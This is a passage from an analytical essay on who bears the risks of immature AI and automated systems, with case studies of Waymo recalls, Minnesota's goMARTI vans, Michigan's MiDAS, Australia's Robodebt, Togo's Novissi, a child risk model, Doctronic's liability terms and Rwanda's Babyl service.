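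Waymo filed a second recall at the same time, after a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic by hand. The car had followed the officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November. Federal investigators are also examining a January crash in which a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica.

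Another fault puts children at risk. Some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove past it. Waymo said it had fixed this by November 2025, but most of the known incidents happened after that, according to *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026). NHTSA is now reviewing whether the fix was adequate.

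These faults matter more for fairness than their small share of the miles suggests. Roadworkers, police officers and children getting off a bus can't easily keep out of a car's way, and the average risk to pedestrians could be very low even if one of these groups faced a greater risk than before. The faults also weaken the assumption that cars get better as they drive more. Waymo tried to fix how its cars behave around construction zones and school buses, but in both cases they kept making the same mistake.

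So the same software can be mature on one road and immature on the next:

| Waymo's service | Evidence by late 2026 | Still immature? |
|---|---|---|
| City streets in the five cities measured | 82% fewer injury crashes over 271.3 million miles | No, for ordinary driving |
| Freeways | Eleven entries into closed lanes in under six weeks | Yes |
| Streets with a stopped school bus | Violations continued after the fix | Yes |
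| Cities that opened in 2026 | Not yet part of the comparison | Probably less so than a new company's service, but unproven |

### Blind riders and wheelchair users

Ride-hailing drivers sometimes refuse to take guide dogs, a problem that driverless taxis can solve for blind people. In September 2025 the US Justice Department sued Uber, alleging that its drivers routinely refused them. When Waymo opened to everyone in Houston in August 2026, Raul Gallegos of the National Federation of the Blind of Texas welcomed the independence it would bring and said that blind riders and their guide dogs could now hail a car with confidence. The head of Epilepsy Foundation Texas was equally enthusiastic about Waymo's service in Dallas, since many people with epilepsy aren't allowed to drive. Waymo published both statements in its own announcements, so they are advertising as well as testimony, but the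 benefits they describe are believable.

Blind riders are still a small part of the business. More than 100,000 people had ridden with Waymo in Houston by then, and most of them could presumably see and could have driven or called an ordinary taxi. The service helps blind riders far more than it helps the other customers, who pay most of its costs. This is better for people with few alternatives than an arrangement in which they alone test the cars.

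Wheelchair users have gained much less. The driver has usually been the one to lower the ramp, help the passenger in and fasten the chair to the floor. No autonomous vehicle can yet do this unaided, according to goMARTI (2025), a shuttle project in Minnesota. In 2025 Waymo was still sending vehicles with human drivers to people who asked for a wheelchair-accessible ride. Disabled people therefore can't be treated as a single group that benefits, because removing the driver frees blind passengers from one kind of discrimination but also takes away help that wheelchair users need to travel.

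### Five vans in Grand Rapids

Grand Rapids, Minnesota, has 11,280 residents and gets about 60 inches of snow a year. Nearly a quarter of its people are 65 or older, and 15.6% have a disability, about twice the state's share. Myrna Peterson, who has used a wheelchair since a car accident nearly three decades ago, co-founded a local group that spent years looking for better transport. The group helped bring in goMARTI, a service with five self-driving vans, three of which have ramps. It began carrying passengers for free in autumn 2022. "It quite literally gets me off the street", Peterson said in the Star Tribune's *Self-driving car project flourishes on Iron Range*.

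The vans carried 18,698 riders in 27 months. Only 891 people booked them, about 8% of the town's population, but 57% of those rode weekly. One rider with a brain injury had given up on the town's buses and stopped going to medical appointments, but then attended six with goMARTI. Residents who couldn't or didn't want to use the app could phone a local call centre, which arranged 1,524 completed rides. After older residents explained that they couldn't walk a block to a stop, the project moved several stops to the doors of their buildings. A University of Minnesota evaluation concluded that the vans helped meet a need for accessible transport. They didn't meet all of it, since they didn't run on Mondays and started at 2 p.m. on other weekdays.

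A trained operator sat in the driver's seat the whole time. In January 2023 the vans drove themselves for only 30.5% of the distance, because snowbanks and falling snow made them brake. By 2024 the share was around 90%. The laser sensors stop working below 0°F, so the operator took over and passengers still got home. When the AI failed, riders with few alternatives may have had a rougher ride, but they lost nothing else.

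The vans had two minor crashes in about 225,000 miles, and neither hurt anyone. In one, a scooter rider ran into the back of a van, and in the other, a driver hit a van from behind as it stopped at a railway crossing. goMARTI treats the low number of crashes as a sign that the technology works, but human drivers in Waymo's five cities would cause fewer than one injury crash over that distance, so you would expect no injuries from an ordinary driver either. The record provides no evidence about how the vans would perform without their operators.

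If a human sits in every van, though, the town may not have needed the AI, since an ordinary van with a driver could have taken the same people to the same clinics. The town got self-driving vans partly because funders were willing to pay for an experiment with them. The next phase has a federal grant of $9.3 million for three more years. If ridership stayed at its 2024 level of 11,566 a year, that would be about $268 per rider, or about $89 if ridership tripled. The grant also pays for research and a larger service, but a county with that much money to spend on transport alone could hire many drivers.

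The residents still seem to have had a good deal. May Mobility, which supplied the vans, used what it learned from Minnesota's winters to improve its vehicles elsewhere. In return, people who had struggled to leave home got free transport that they had asked for, with a human to correct the software's mistakes.

### A school shuttle at eight miles an hour

In October 2018, seven months after Herzberg's death, NHTSA ordered the transport company Transdev to stop carrying schoolchildren in a driverless shuttle in Babcock Ranch, a planned community in Florida. The regulator had allowed Transdev to import the shuttle for a demonstration, but the company hadn't disclosed that it would use it as a school bus. School buses have to meet strict safety standards because they carry what the regulator called "a vulnerable population".

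Transdev replied that the shuttle had carried only five children, one day a week for five weeks, at 8 miles an hour on private roads, with a human safety monitor on board, according to Auto Connected Car News' *Mini Self-Driving School Bus Stopped by NHTSA* (2018). On other days the children walked or cycled to school, as School Transportation News' *NHTSA Orders Autonomous School Shuttle to Stop Operating* reports.

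At that speed, the shuttle may well have been safer than a bicycle, but nobody had checked, because Transdev had not told the regulator. The children also needed the ride far less than Peterson did, and they couldn't weigh the risk for themselves. When the shuttle was stopped, they lost one lift a week. An order to stop goMARTI would have left some people stuck at home, so a regulator would have needed much better evidence of danger to justify it.

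### Who gets the cars first

Rural Minnesota got its self-driving vans about three years before Waymo started testing in Minneapolis, as a Star Tribune commentary pointed out. It is unusual for a rural area to come first. Waymo operates in 15 US cities and has been expanding to places such as Denver, Las Vegas and Tampa, where a car can find its next paying passenger quickly. In Grand Rapids, the vans carried 1.3 riders per hour. At a hypothetical fare of $10, they would take in $13 an hour, which wouldn't pay the operator. Rural areas also have poorer road markings, slower internet and fewer people experienced in applying for grants.

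Regulation also affects where companies test. Uber had moved test cars to Arizona after California revoked their registrations in December 2016, in a dispute over whether the company needed a permit. Arizona, where Herzberg lived, regulated testing less strictly.

It is harder to say whether poor districts within a city get more testing or less service. Waymo notes that its cars mostly drive where customers want to go, which suggests that less service is the more likely problem wherever fares are too high for local people. But cars also drive through districts where few people hire them. A city could measure this by comparing the miles robotaxis drive in each neighbourhood with the trips that begin or end there. Suppose they cover 100,000 miles a month in each of two districts, and residents of one take 20,000 rides while residents of the other take 500. People in the second district would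 live with the same amount of robotaxi traffic but take a fortieth of the rides. Waymo's headline figures are by city, so they can't show such a gap.

There are strong arguments for starting in well-served cities. Riders there can take a bus instead, and faults are found faster. Waymo drove roughly 50 million miles between April and June 2026. At that rate, its fleet takes about ten hours to cover the distance goMARTI drove in 27 months. Crowded streets also have more injuries to prevent. Human drivers cause 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, compared with 0.67 and 0.56 for Waymo. Each mile Waymo takes over from human drivers therefore prevents about four times as many injury crashes in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

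But city driving won't reveal every problem that self-driving cars will have in the countryside. A fleet could drive a hundred million miles in Phoenix without encountering snow. Americans also die at a higher rate per mile on rural roads. Many of those roads are fast, and Waymo's cars have recently had trouble on high-speed roads. And if companies operate only where fares cover their costs, towns like Grand Rapids may never get the mature technology, even if city riders and pedestrians have spent years helping to improve it.

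The two approaches can be combined. Driverless cars could start on the city streets where they have the best record, while people without transport immediately get vans with a human operator. The AI can learn during these trips, and the operator can leave only when the software is safe on those roads and in that weather. In a town with wheelchair users, someone would still have to ride along to work the ramp.

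## Public services that people cannot refuse

The residents of Grand Rapids asked for their vans and could stop riding in them, but someone who loses her unemployment benefit because of a software error can't take her claim to another agency. She may not be able to pay the rent while she disputes the decision. Some people never asked for the service at all, such as a family whose child is rated as at risk by a government model. Consent gives a clinic's patients some protection, but it does little to protect people who can't realistically refuse.

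A welfare agency also has different incentives from a clinic. A clinic that gives bad care may lose patients, but an agency that wrongly refuses a claim keeps the money unless somebody makes it pay. Suppose an agency sends 1,000 people false demands for $1,000 each. If 400 prove the demand wrong and the other 600 give up and pay, the agency collects $600,000 that nobody owed, and the mistake will appear as a saving in its budget, though its officials may be honest.

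Agencies still have good reasons to check claims. Michigan paid billions of dollars to real fraudsters during the Covid-19 pandemic, according to Bridge Michigan (2024), and auditors later found more than $245 million in possibly improper payments to people who were dead, in prison or in nursing homes. A system that catches such payments protects everyone who relies on the fund, but its errors fall on people who can't opt out.

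### Eubanks's thesis

The political scientist Virginia Eubanks (2018), in *Automating Inequality*, argues that governments try new systems on poor people first because they have few means to object. Her reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. An agency meets the least resistance from people who depend on it and have little money, legal help or public sympathy.
2. So it tries its most intrusive systems on them first.
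3. Mistakes last longer there, because the people they harm can't force anyone to fix them.

In one of her cases, Indiana denied a million applications for health care, food stamps and cash benefits over three years because its new computer system treated any mistake as a "failure to cooperate". NPR reports that Omega Young told her local office she was in hospital and lost her benefits anyway. She could no longer afford her medication or her rent. She died on 1 March 2009 and won her appeal the next day.

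Eubanks also calls the new data systems "more evolution than revolution", because she thinks they continue a punitive approach to poverty that dates from the 1820s. If she is right, a more accurate system won't help much in an agency whose real aim is to have fewer claimants.

Her cases alone can't show that governments and companies start with the poor, because all of them involve poor people. You would also have to look at the many systems that started elsewhere. Banks scored people who wanted loans, for example, and Waymo began with paying customers in cities. The thesis is more plausible for systems that police people than for systems that sell them something. Two large debt-collection schemes, which are of the first kind, offer a test.

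### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) recounts that the recession had left the agency owing the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that auditors thought it might have overlooked millions in overpayments. The state wanted MiDAS to reduce fraud and raise revenue. Staff had thought fraud findings too punitive, and a contractor recommended automation partly to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud", according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*.

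The court describes the process in detail:

1. MiDAS compared each claimant's benefits with the wages her employer reported for the same quarter. If the employer gave only a quarterly total, the software spread it evenly over 13 weeks, so a person who had worked for five weeks and then lost her job seemed to have been earning all along.
2. When wages and benefits seemed to overlap, the software sent her a questionnaire. It asked whether she had intentionally given false information and why she believed she was entitled to benefits.
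3. If she didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, MiDAS recorded intentional fraud. It did the same if she ticked "I needed the money", even if she had denied giving false information.
4. The agency demanded the benefits back with a penalty of two to four times the amount, plus interest of 1% a month. If she didn't appeal within 30 days and didn't pay, the state could take her tax refunds and then part of her wages.

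Many people never had a real chance to reply. MiDAS searched six years of claims, so it sent questionnaires to people who had long since stopped receiving benefits. Claimants who had chosen paperless contact got a generic email that didn't mention fraud. When letters came back undelivered, the software kept sending letters to the same address.

Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the people who sued, got a demand to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. She said she hadn't known about the questionnaire, although, according to the record, someone checked her online account 22 times between its arrival and the finding of fraud. Even if she saw and ignored it, failing to answer a form is poor evidence of fraud.

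Carr puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the commonly quoted 93% error rate covers only the findings that no human reviewed. When the article was published, Michigan had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings were false, and it was still checking.

A human reviewer protects people only if she is allowed to disagree with the software. The agency estimated that only about 14.8% of the findings potentially came from the software alone. If that is right, the software decided about 7,400 of the 50,000 cases by itself, and staff were involved in most of the 20,000 false findings. The estimate may be too low, because the two sides in court didn't use "auto-adjudication" consistently. Still, staff who made these decisions had to follow the same if-then rules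 as the software.

The agency turned off automated fraud findings in August 2015, four months after claimants sued. It later reviewed the old cases and overturned every finding based on a failure to reply. In January 2024, nearly nine years after the legal battle began, a judge approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,200 people, an average of $6,250 before legal fees. Michigan Public (2022) reported that the settlement excluded people whose money the state first took before a cut-off date. The state had already refunded money to others, but Carr notes that many spent it on the lawyers they had needed to clear their names. Some had lost their homes or gone bankrupt in the meantime.

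The courts did not hold the agency's supervisors personally liable either. Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) reports that a federal appeals court ruled in the supervisors' favour because the claimants hadn't shown that the procedures broke any clearly established law.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme involved a similar mistake on a larger scale. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and was the main part of a budget package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. A royal commission, a powerful kind of public inquiry, later called the scheme "crude and cruel". *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) quotes at length from the commission's report, which explains how the scheme worked.

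Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Robodebt took the income that an employer had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and divided it evenly among the fortnights. Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in ten fortnights of full-time work and claims benefits for the other 16, when she earns nothing. Averaging gives her an income of A$500 in every fortnight. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$300 a fortnight, the system calculates that she was overpaid A$100 in each of the 16 fortnights. She owes nothing but gets a bill for A$1,600, perhaps with a 10% penalty.

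The formula can be exactly right for someone with a steady wage, but it goes wrong for people with casual, seasonal or interrupted work. The scheme was therefore least accurate for people with the least secure incomes.

Before Robodebt, officials checked about 20,000 suspicious files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. By late 2016 the government was sending 20,000 letters a week. Recipients had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The designers left the compliance section's phone number off the letters to force people online. In pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact. If people didn't make contact, the system averaged their income and raised any debt that resulted.

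According to the Federal Court's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of almost A$2,000 each. The judge called it "a massive failure of public administration".

Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. By January 2017 the press was reporting many cases of people with false debts, and the commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then. Instead, ministers attacked the people who complained, and the scheme continued for almost three more years.

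In the 2021 settlement, the government agreed to pay A$112 million on top of cancelling the debts and refunding what it had taken. The royal commission then uncovered evidence that officials had tried to mislead investigators, and the claimants' lawyers appealed. On 23 June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million in compensation. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says people who chose a fixed payment should get it between October 2026 and March 2027, but payments based on individual assessments won't start until mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

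*Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (The New Daily, 2026) reports that about 125,000 people registered for the new compensation, which averages A$3,800 each. Around 450,000 people had been affected. Some of the others weren't eligible, but compensation again depended on noticing and answering an official message. The affair has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, well over what it had hoped to save. No payment can undo the worst harm. The judge thanked two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

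According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*, Australia's anti-corruption commission found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by misleading another department and an investigation. The commission didn't refer them for prosecution because too little of the evidence was admissible in court.

Both schemes support much of Eubanks's thesis, but Robodebt's victims did object, loudly and within months. Their objections did the government little harm. Australia's 2016 removal of a six-year limit on recovering social security debts fits her argument particularly well, since the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) saw no reason to treat benefit recipients differently from other debtors. Both governments were also looking for savings, which explains a lot. Not everyone accused through MiDAS had been poor, and some had homes to lose, so depending on the agency seems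 to have mattered more than poverty itself.

### What simple software can teach about AI

MiDAS flagged fraud with if-then rules and Robodebt averaged income by simple division, so neither was AI in the present sense. A current AI model could read payslips, detect that a student works only in the summer, and draft a query to her employer. It would probably have avoided many of these false accusations if someone had told it to look for innocent explanations.

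But the worst errors came from officials' instructions to the software, which treated silence as guilt and made the accused person disprove the debt. A much more capable AI with the same instructions would still accuse people who hadn't opened their email. It might also be harder to challenge, because nobody can check a complex model's judgment by hand, as a welfare group could do to show why averaging was wrong.

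Both schemes also made it easy for an agency to accuse people, while responding remained hard. Robodebt sent its letters without hiring 52 times as many staff, but each recipient still had to hunt for old payslips. AI could reduce the work on either side. An agency could use it to check each case thoroughly before writing to anyone, but an agency with a savings target to meet will be tempted to just write to more people.

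### Novissi

Togo used machine learning for the opposite purpose, to identify which poor people should get money. In April 2020, soon after Covid-19 arrived, the government launched Novissi, a programme of emergency payments by mobile phone. It began with informal workers around the capital, Lomé, who had lost income in the lockdown. The government then wanted to reach the poorest people in the countryside, but it had no register of household incomes and its last census was from 2011.

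Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, explain how they helped choose the recipients. They used estimates from satellite images to identify the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest districts. They then surveyed thousands of phone users about their living conditions and trained a model to predict poverty from records of phone use. The programme paid the people the model rated poorest, provided they had registered. This phase covered 57,000 people, according to the World Bank's *Prioritizing the poorest and most vulnerable in West Africa* (2021).

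There was enough money for 29% of the people in these cantons. Aiken and colleagues estimated how many of the poorest 29% each method would miss:

| Way of choosing recipients | Share of the poorest left out |
|---|---|
| Machine learning on phone records | 53% |
| The poorest occupations | 59% |
| The poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% |
| The poorest cantons | 67% |
| The lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% |
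| Random choice | 70% |
| Informal occupations, the original rule | 78% |

The model would miss 53% of the poorest people, but every other method Togo could have used at the time was worse. With 60,000 places, the model would reach about 28,200 of the poorest people, compared with about 24,600 for the best occupation rule. The original rule did worse than a lottery because the government had designed it for people who lost work in the lockdown, not for the poorest.

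A good register would have missed fewer of the poorest people than the phone model. In a simulation of a nationwide programme, phone data missed 50% of the poorest, while a well-calibrated formula based on household characteristics missed 37%. Togo couldn't build such a register in the middle of a pandemic, which justified using the phone model in 2020, but that justification gets weaker each year. The model's precision also fell by 10 to 14% when the model or its phone data were about 18 months old, which nearly cancelled its advantage over choosing recipients by district.

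The registration requirements also left people out. Applicants needed a voter card and a phone, and in rural areas only 33% of women owned a phone, compared with 71% of men. About 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of them eventually succeeded, after an average of four tries. If these steps were independent, of every 100 of the poorest voters in the chosen cantons, 40 would try to register, 29 would succeed and the model would pick about 14. The model was no more likely to wrongly exclude women than men, but women without a phone could not apply.

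In a randomized trial reported in *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues), surveys found that the money improved people's food security and mental health. Phone data didn't show similar effects, so a model that can help find poor people may not be able to measure whether the aid worked. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) later compared methods in Bangladesh and Togo. Household formulas were the most accurate, but phone data was more cost-effective where a programme has little money for each household it screens. The paper estimates that phone data would be the best approach for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes.

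Novissi was tried first on poor people, which fits Eubanks's account, but the reason was different: they were the people Togo wanted to pay. Errors were also much less dangerous than in Michigan. People the model overlooked missed a few small payments they badly needed, but nobody seized their wages. If the same phone records were used to cut people off a benefit they already had, a 53% error rate would be indefensible.

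### A risk score for 3.9 million children

Child protection is harder to classify, because a high score might bring a family help or unwelcome scrutiny. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes a government model that scores 3.9 million children in an unnamed Latin American country. The model combines 280 variables from sources such as school and criminal records. Every month it produces lists for local childhood offices in pilot areas, with alerts for the 5% of children who score highest.

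The model predicts entry into a programme that separates children from their families, rather than predicting abuse or neglect directly. Its developers tested five possible targets and chose this one because the model could predict it best. A child who suffers badly but never comes to the agency's attention counts as a child with no problem. The model may therefore direct staff towards families like those the state already knows.

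The model's headline score was 0.94, on a scale where 1 means that it ranks every child who was separated above every child who wasn't. At the threshold for alerts, though, it detected only 73% of separations. Only about 3 children in 1,000 are separated, or about 30 in a group of 10,000. In a group that size, the system would flag 500 children, including about 22 of those 30, and miss the other 8. The remaining 478 or so flagged children would never enter the programme. That many false alerts might be acceptable if an alert leads to an offer of childcare, but not if it leads an official to suspect the parents.

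Scores rose as parents' education and the income of their municipality fell, so the auditors describe the model as a poverty detector. Indigenous children got higher scores even though the developers had left out indigenous status. The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds and children with no information about their parents, although its training data included neither group. By the definition used here, it was immature for those children, even if it performed well for others.

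The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it, so the parents could hardly complain about the faults it found. Galdon Clavell and Magaard assume that the system is still running. They count 234 known public-sector algorithms in Latin America, but fewer than 20 independent audits and assessments of deployed systems published in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. This is good evidence for the third step in Eubanks's argument, that mistakes last longer when the people they affect can't force anyone to fix them.

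### Reaching a person, and winning an appeal

In 2025 the US Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits, put an AI agent on its national phone line. The agent answers callers' questions but doesn't decide their claims, so it is a much milder use of automation than MiDAS. If it tells a caller at once when her payment will arrive, she avoids a long wait and staff have more time for difficult cases.

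The danger lies in the calls the AI can't handle. Suppose 1,000 people call an agency and 400 of the calls end without the caller reaching a person. Perhaps all 400 callers got their answer, or 300 did and the other 100 hung up in frustration, including one with a week left to appeal. The agency would count 400 calls handled by the AI in either case, so it would have to ring some of those callers back to find out. It should also let anyone who asks for a person join the queue straight away, without having to persuade the AI first. Many callers are old or disabled, and for some of them the phone is the only practical way to reach the agency.

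Under Robodebt, managers told compliance staff to send callers back to the website, so even people who found a phone number often got no help. The royal commission recommended more face-to-face help, more social workers and a choice of online, phone or in-person contact. These measures cost money and would have reduced the savings that justified the scheme. But, as with displaced clinics in health care, saving money by removing the staff who would have caught the errors does not make a service more efficient.

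People in both Michigan and Australia could formally appeal, but in practice they had to know about the decision, understand it and act in time. Many Michigan claimants learned of the finding only after the 30 days to appeal had passed, and the notices didn't mention that they could still appeal late for a good reason. Australian debt notices didn't explain how the debt was calculated.

A successful appeal didn't always help other people either. Australian tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, yet the scheme continued. If a bad rule gives 10,000 people false debts and 5% of them appeal and win, an agency that corrects only those cases leaves 9,500 people with false debts. A class action can help the rest, but only if somebody pays for it. The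 judge in the 2021 case doubted it would have gone ahead if the law firm hadn't taken it on a no-win, no-fee basis.

The royal commission proposed that agencies tell people when they automate decisions, give them a clear way to seek review, and publish the rules so that independent experts can examine them. It also proposed a public body with the power to audit such systems, which would help people who never appeal. Unless the law expressly allows otherwise, the commission said, staff should stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it. This would protect the 400 people in the opening example who fought the false demand. The 600 who stayed silent need the agency to prove the debt before it takes any money. Australian officials had usually tried to do this when they checked 20,000 files a year by hand.

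## What is owed to the first users

Australia compensated people for Robodebt only after years of litigation. A company or agency that launches an immature AI can decide in advance what it will owe the people it harms. Six promises matter most: to compensate people for injuries, to keep a useful service going after the pilot, to plan for its closure, to share the gains from users' data, to give users a say in how the service works and when it stops, and to publish the results. These promises shift some of the burden of early mistakes from the first users to the developer and to the later users who benefit from the corrections.

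### Doctronic's $200 limit

If first users pay their own hospital bills when the AI injures them, they are subsidising later users, who may be much better off.

When Utah let Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions, the company's terms stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that its services created no doctor–patient relationship. They also limited any claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient who renewed one drug every month at $4 would have paid $24 in six months, so she could have recovered at most $200, even if a mistaken renewal had caused a stroke.

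In its May memorandum, four months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) objected that Doctronic was in effect exercising the clinical judgment that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. It proposed that the company delete the malpractice clause without replacing it, stop denying that a doctor–patient relationship exists for renewals, and lift the cap on claims about renewals.

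Doctronic has made most of these changes. Under its *Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, every renewal counts as the practice of medicine by a named doctor, even if that doctor never looks at it. The malpractice clause is gone, and the $200 cap no longer applies to renewals. But the company now limits what it will pay to whatever its insurance covers, and the terms don't give the amount. Suppose the insurance pays at most $1 million in total, and a software fault injures 20 people who each need $200,000. Together they would need $4 million and might get a quarter of it.

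Patients must also take most disputes to private arbitration, and they give up the right to join a class action unless they post a letter to San Francisco within 30 days of registering. This matters because much of the compensation for MiDAS and Robodebt came through class actions.

The $200 cap still applies to Doctronic's free chatbot, which offers general health information. Its users agree not to rely on its answers without promptly reviewing them with a physician or another qualified professional. Someone without a doctor can hardly keep that promise, so people with few alternatives may use the product with the weakest protections.

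### Compensation without proof of fault

Removing every cap would still leave many injured people with nothing. To win a malpractice case, a patient usually has to show that somebody was negligent, but an immature AI can injure her through an error that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Courts also haven't worked out whether the company behind an AI is as responsible as a prescribing doctor, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet", according to Mello in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). A first user might therefore have to bring the test case.

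Research ethics offers a better model. The CIOMS guidelines call for free treatment and compensation for people harmed by a study, whether or not anyone was at fault. American federal rules are much weaker, requiring only that researchers tell people in riskier studies whether any compensation is available. Yet the United States has had a no-fault compensation scheme for vaccine injuries since the 1980s, funded by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents.

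A similar levy could work for AI. Suppose a serious injury costs $50,000 on average. If one renewal in 100,000 causes such an injury, a levy of 50 cents per renewal would cover the cost. If one in 1,000 does, the levy would have to be $50, more than 12 times what Doctronic charges. If a company can't afford no-fault compensation, its service may be too dangerous, or its price may be low only because injured patients pay for their own injuries.

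The main difficulty is proving what caused an injury. A patient on a blood thinner may have a serious bleed no matter who renews her prescription. The vaccine scheme lists certain injuries and presumes that a vaccine caused them if they appear within a set time. An AI fund could presume the same of a chatbot that failed to ask about bleeding if the patient had a serious bleed within 30 days. The fund would then pay some people whom the AI hadn't hurt, but that seems better than making sick people prove how software affected them.

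### Babyl in Rwanda

Compensation for injuries does not help patients who lose a working service. Patients in Rwanda lost Babyl, a telephone health service that the British company Babylon launched there in 2016. They dialled a code on an ordinary mobile phone and spoke to a nurse or doctor, who could text them a code for a prescription or laboratory test. In March 2020 the government signed a ten-year partnership with the company (Rwanda Development Board, *Government of Rwanda, Babyl partner to provide digital healthcare to all Rwandans*, 2020). By August 2023 Babyl had 2.4 million registered users and had provided more than 3.5 million consultations (The EastAfrican, *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare*, 2023).

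Babylon told investors that AI would make primary care cheaper and easier to get, but people did most of the work in Rwanda. Amref's *A digital health service in Rwanda enables patients in remote areas* (2019) describes 75 doctors and 120 nurses receiving 2,500 to 3,000 calls a day. In 2021 Babylon had yet to introduce its AI in Rwanda but planned to do so that year. INSEAD later reported that Babyl was starting to use AI in call centres and public health centres to sort patients by urgency. Babyl's history therefore provides little evidence about the safety of AI, though it provides a good deal about what happens when a digital service disappears.

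The care seems to have been good. In *The Medium Matters* (Steiny Wellsjo, Gertler and colleagues, 2025), trained actors posed as patients with malaria or a cold in 2,532 visits and calls. Babyl's clinicians managed malaria as well as clinics did, and managed colds correctly almost 30 percentage points more often, mainly by avoiding needless drugs and tests. The researchers attribute this largely to better communication by phone. Callers also waited over an hour less and paid 20 to 40% less. The Gates Foundation funded the study and had also supported Babyl.

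On 7 August 2023 a deal to rescue Babylon collapsed, and its American businesses were soon in bankruptcy. Two weeks later Babyl's managing director, Shivon Byamukama, was still looking for investors, and clinicians were still taking calls six days a week. Babyl's ten-year partnership ended after three and a half years. A former employee told allAfrica that the service stopped around 7 September. The health ministry advised people who fell ill to go to the nearest health facility.

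For many patients this meant queuing at clinics again. Steiny Wellsjo and colleagues estimate that Babyl handled almost 10% of outpatient consultations at the time of their study. If all those patients went to clinics instead, the clinics would have about 11% more people to see.

Accounts of what happened next conflict. Steiny Wellsjo and colleagues write that a Rwandan company, Irembo, took over Babyl's operations in 2023, and that the service's share of consultations had risen to 25% by 2024. But *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* (2026) reports that the service halted in September 2023 for a redesign. A halt seems more likely, since Irembo is among the institutions behind that paper and the news reports from 2023 match its account.

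The government has since expanded its own digital system, e-Ubuzima. Mulisa, Mutabazi and colleagues present it as Babyl's successor, and quote a man who can now call his doctor in the morning and collect his medicine that afternoon. But the system's main purpose is to replace paper records in public health facilities, according to The New Times' *Rwanda launches AI-powered mobile apps to improve health services*. The ministry has also planned a virtual hospital, from which specialists in Kigali would treat patients around the country. Both projects are useful, but neither clearly replaces a national phone line staffed by nurses and doctors.

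### Keeping a service going, or closing it properly

The Declaration of Helsinki requires researchers and sponsors to arrange, before a trial starts, for participants to keep getting any treatment that they still need and that the trial finds beneficial and reasonably safe. The sponsor, the health system or the government may provide it. Participants must hear about the arrangement when they consent, and an ethics committee must approve any exception.

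The usual reason for this duty is that people who took a risk to test something have a special claim to it if it works. Early AI services add another reason, because they may displace other care. If a clinic closes because of an AI service and the service then shuts down, the clinic's patients are worse off than if the service had never launched.

Babyl offered ordinary care rather than a trial, so the declaration didn't apply. Even if it had, a promise from Babylon would have been worth little after the bankruptcy. Such a promise has to be backed by money that the company's creditors can't reach. Babyl handled up to 4,000 consultations a day, six days a week. If each cost $2, a figure invented for this example, six months of service at that volume would cost about $1.25 million. The Gates Foundation had subsidised Babyl with $2.2 million, according to Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *Babylon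 Health files for US Chapter 7 bankruptcy*. Funders could insist that part of such a grant stay in reserve.

An exit plan would also cover notice to patients, the transfer of their records and the government's right to keep running the software. Rwanda's health minister met Babyl's management to draw up a contingency plan on the day the rescue failed, which was far too late to negotiate these terms. Records were a problem even while the service was running, because staff at health centres couldn't see Babyl's notes.

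The duty to continue should apply only to services that have proved useful, and only until patients can get something equally good elsewhere. A duty to continue forever would discourage companies from starting anything, and many pilots should end. If a service fails its evaluation, the company should close it, but it still has to tell its patients and make sure nobody is left waiting for a test result or a prescription.

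### A share in the gains from data

First users also give the developer valuable data. Doctronic promises not to sell or use information from Utah renewals for advertising, marketing or any other commercial purpose, even after removing patients' names. This protects patients' privacy but doesn't give them a share of any gains. Doctronic can still profit from the pilot, because good results in Utah should help it win permission in other states.

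Users of the free chatbot get less protection here too. Once Doctronic anonymizes their data, it may use that data for any lawful purpose, including improving its products.

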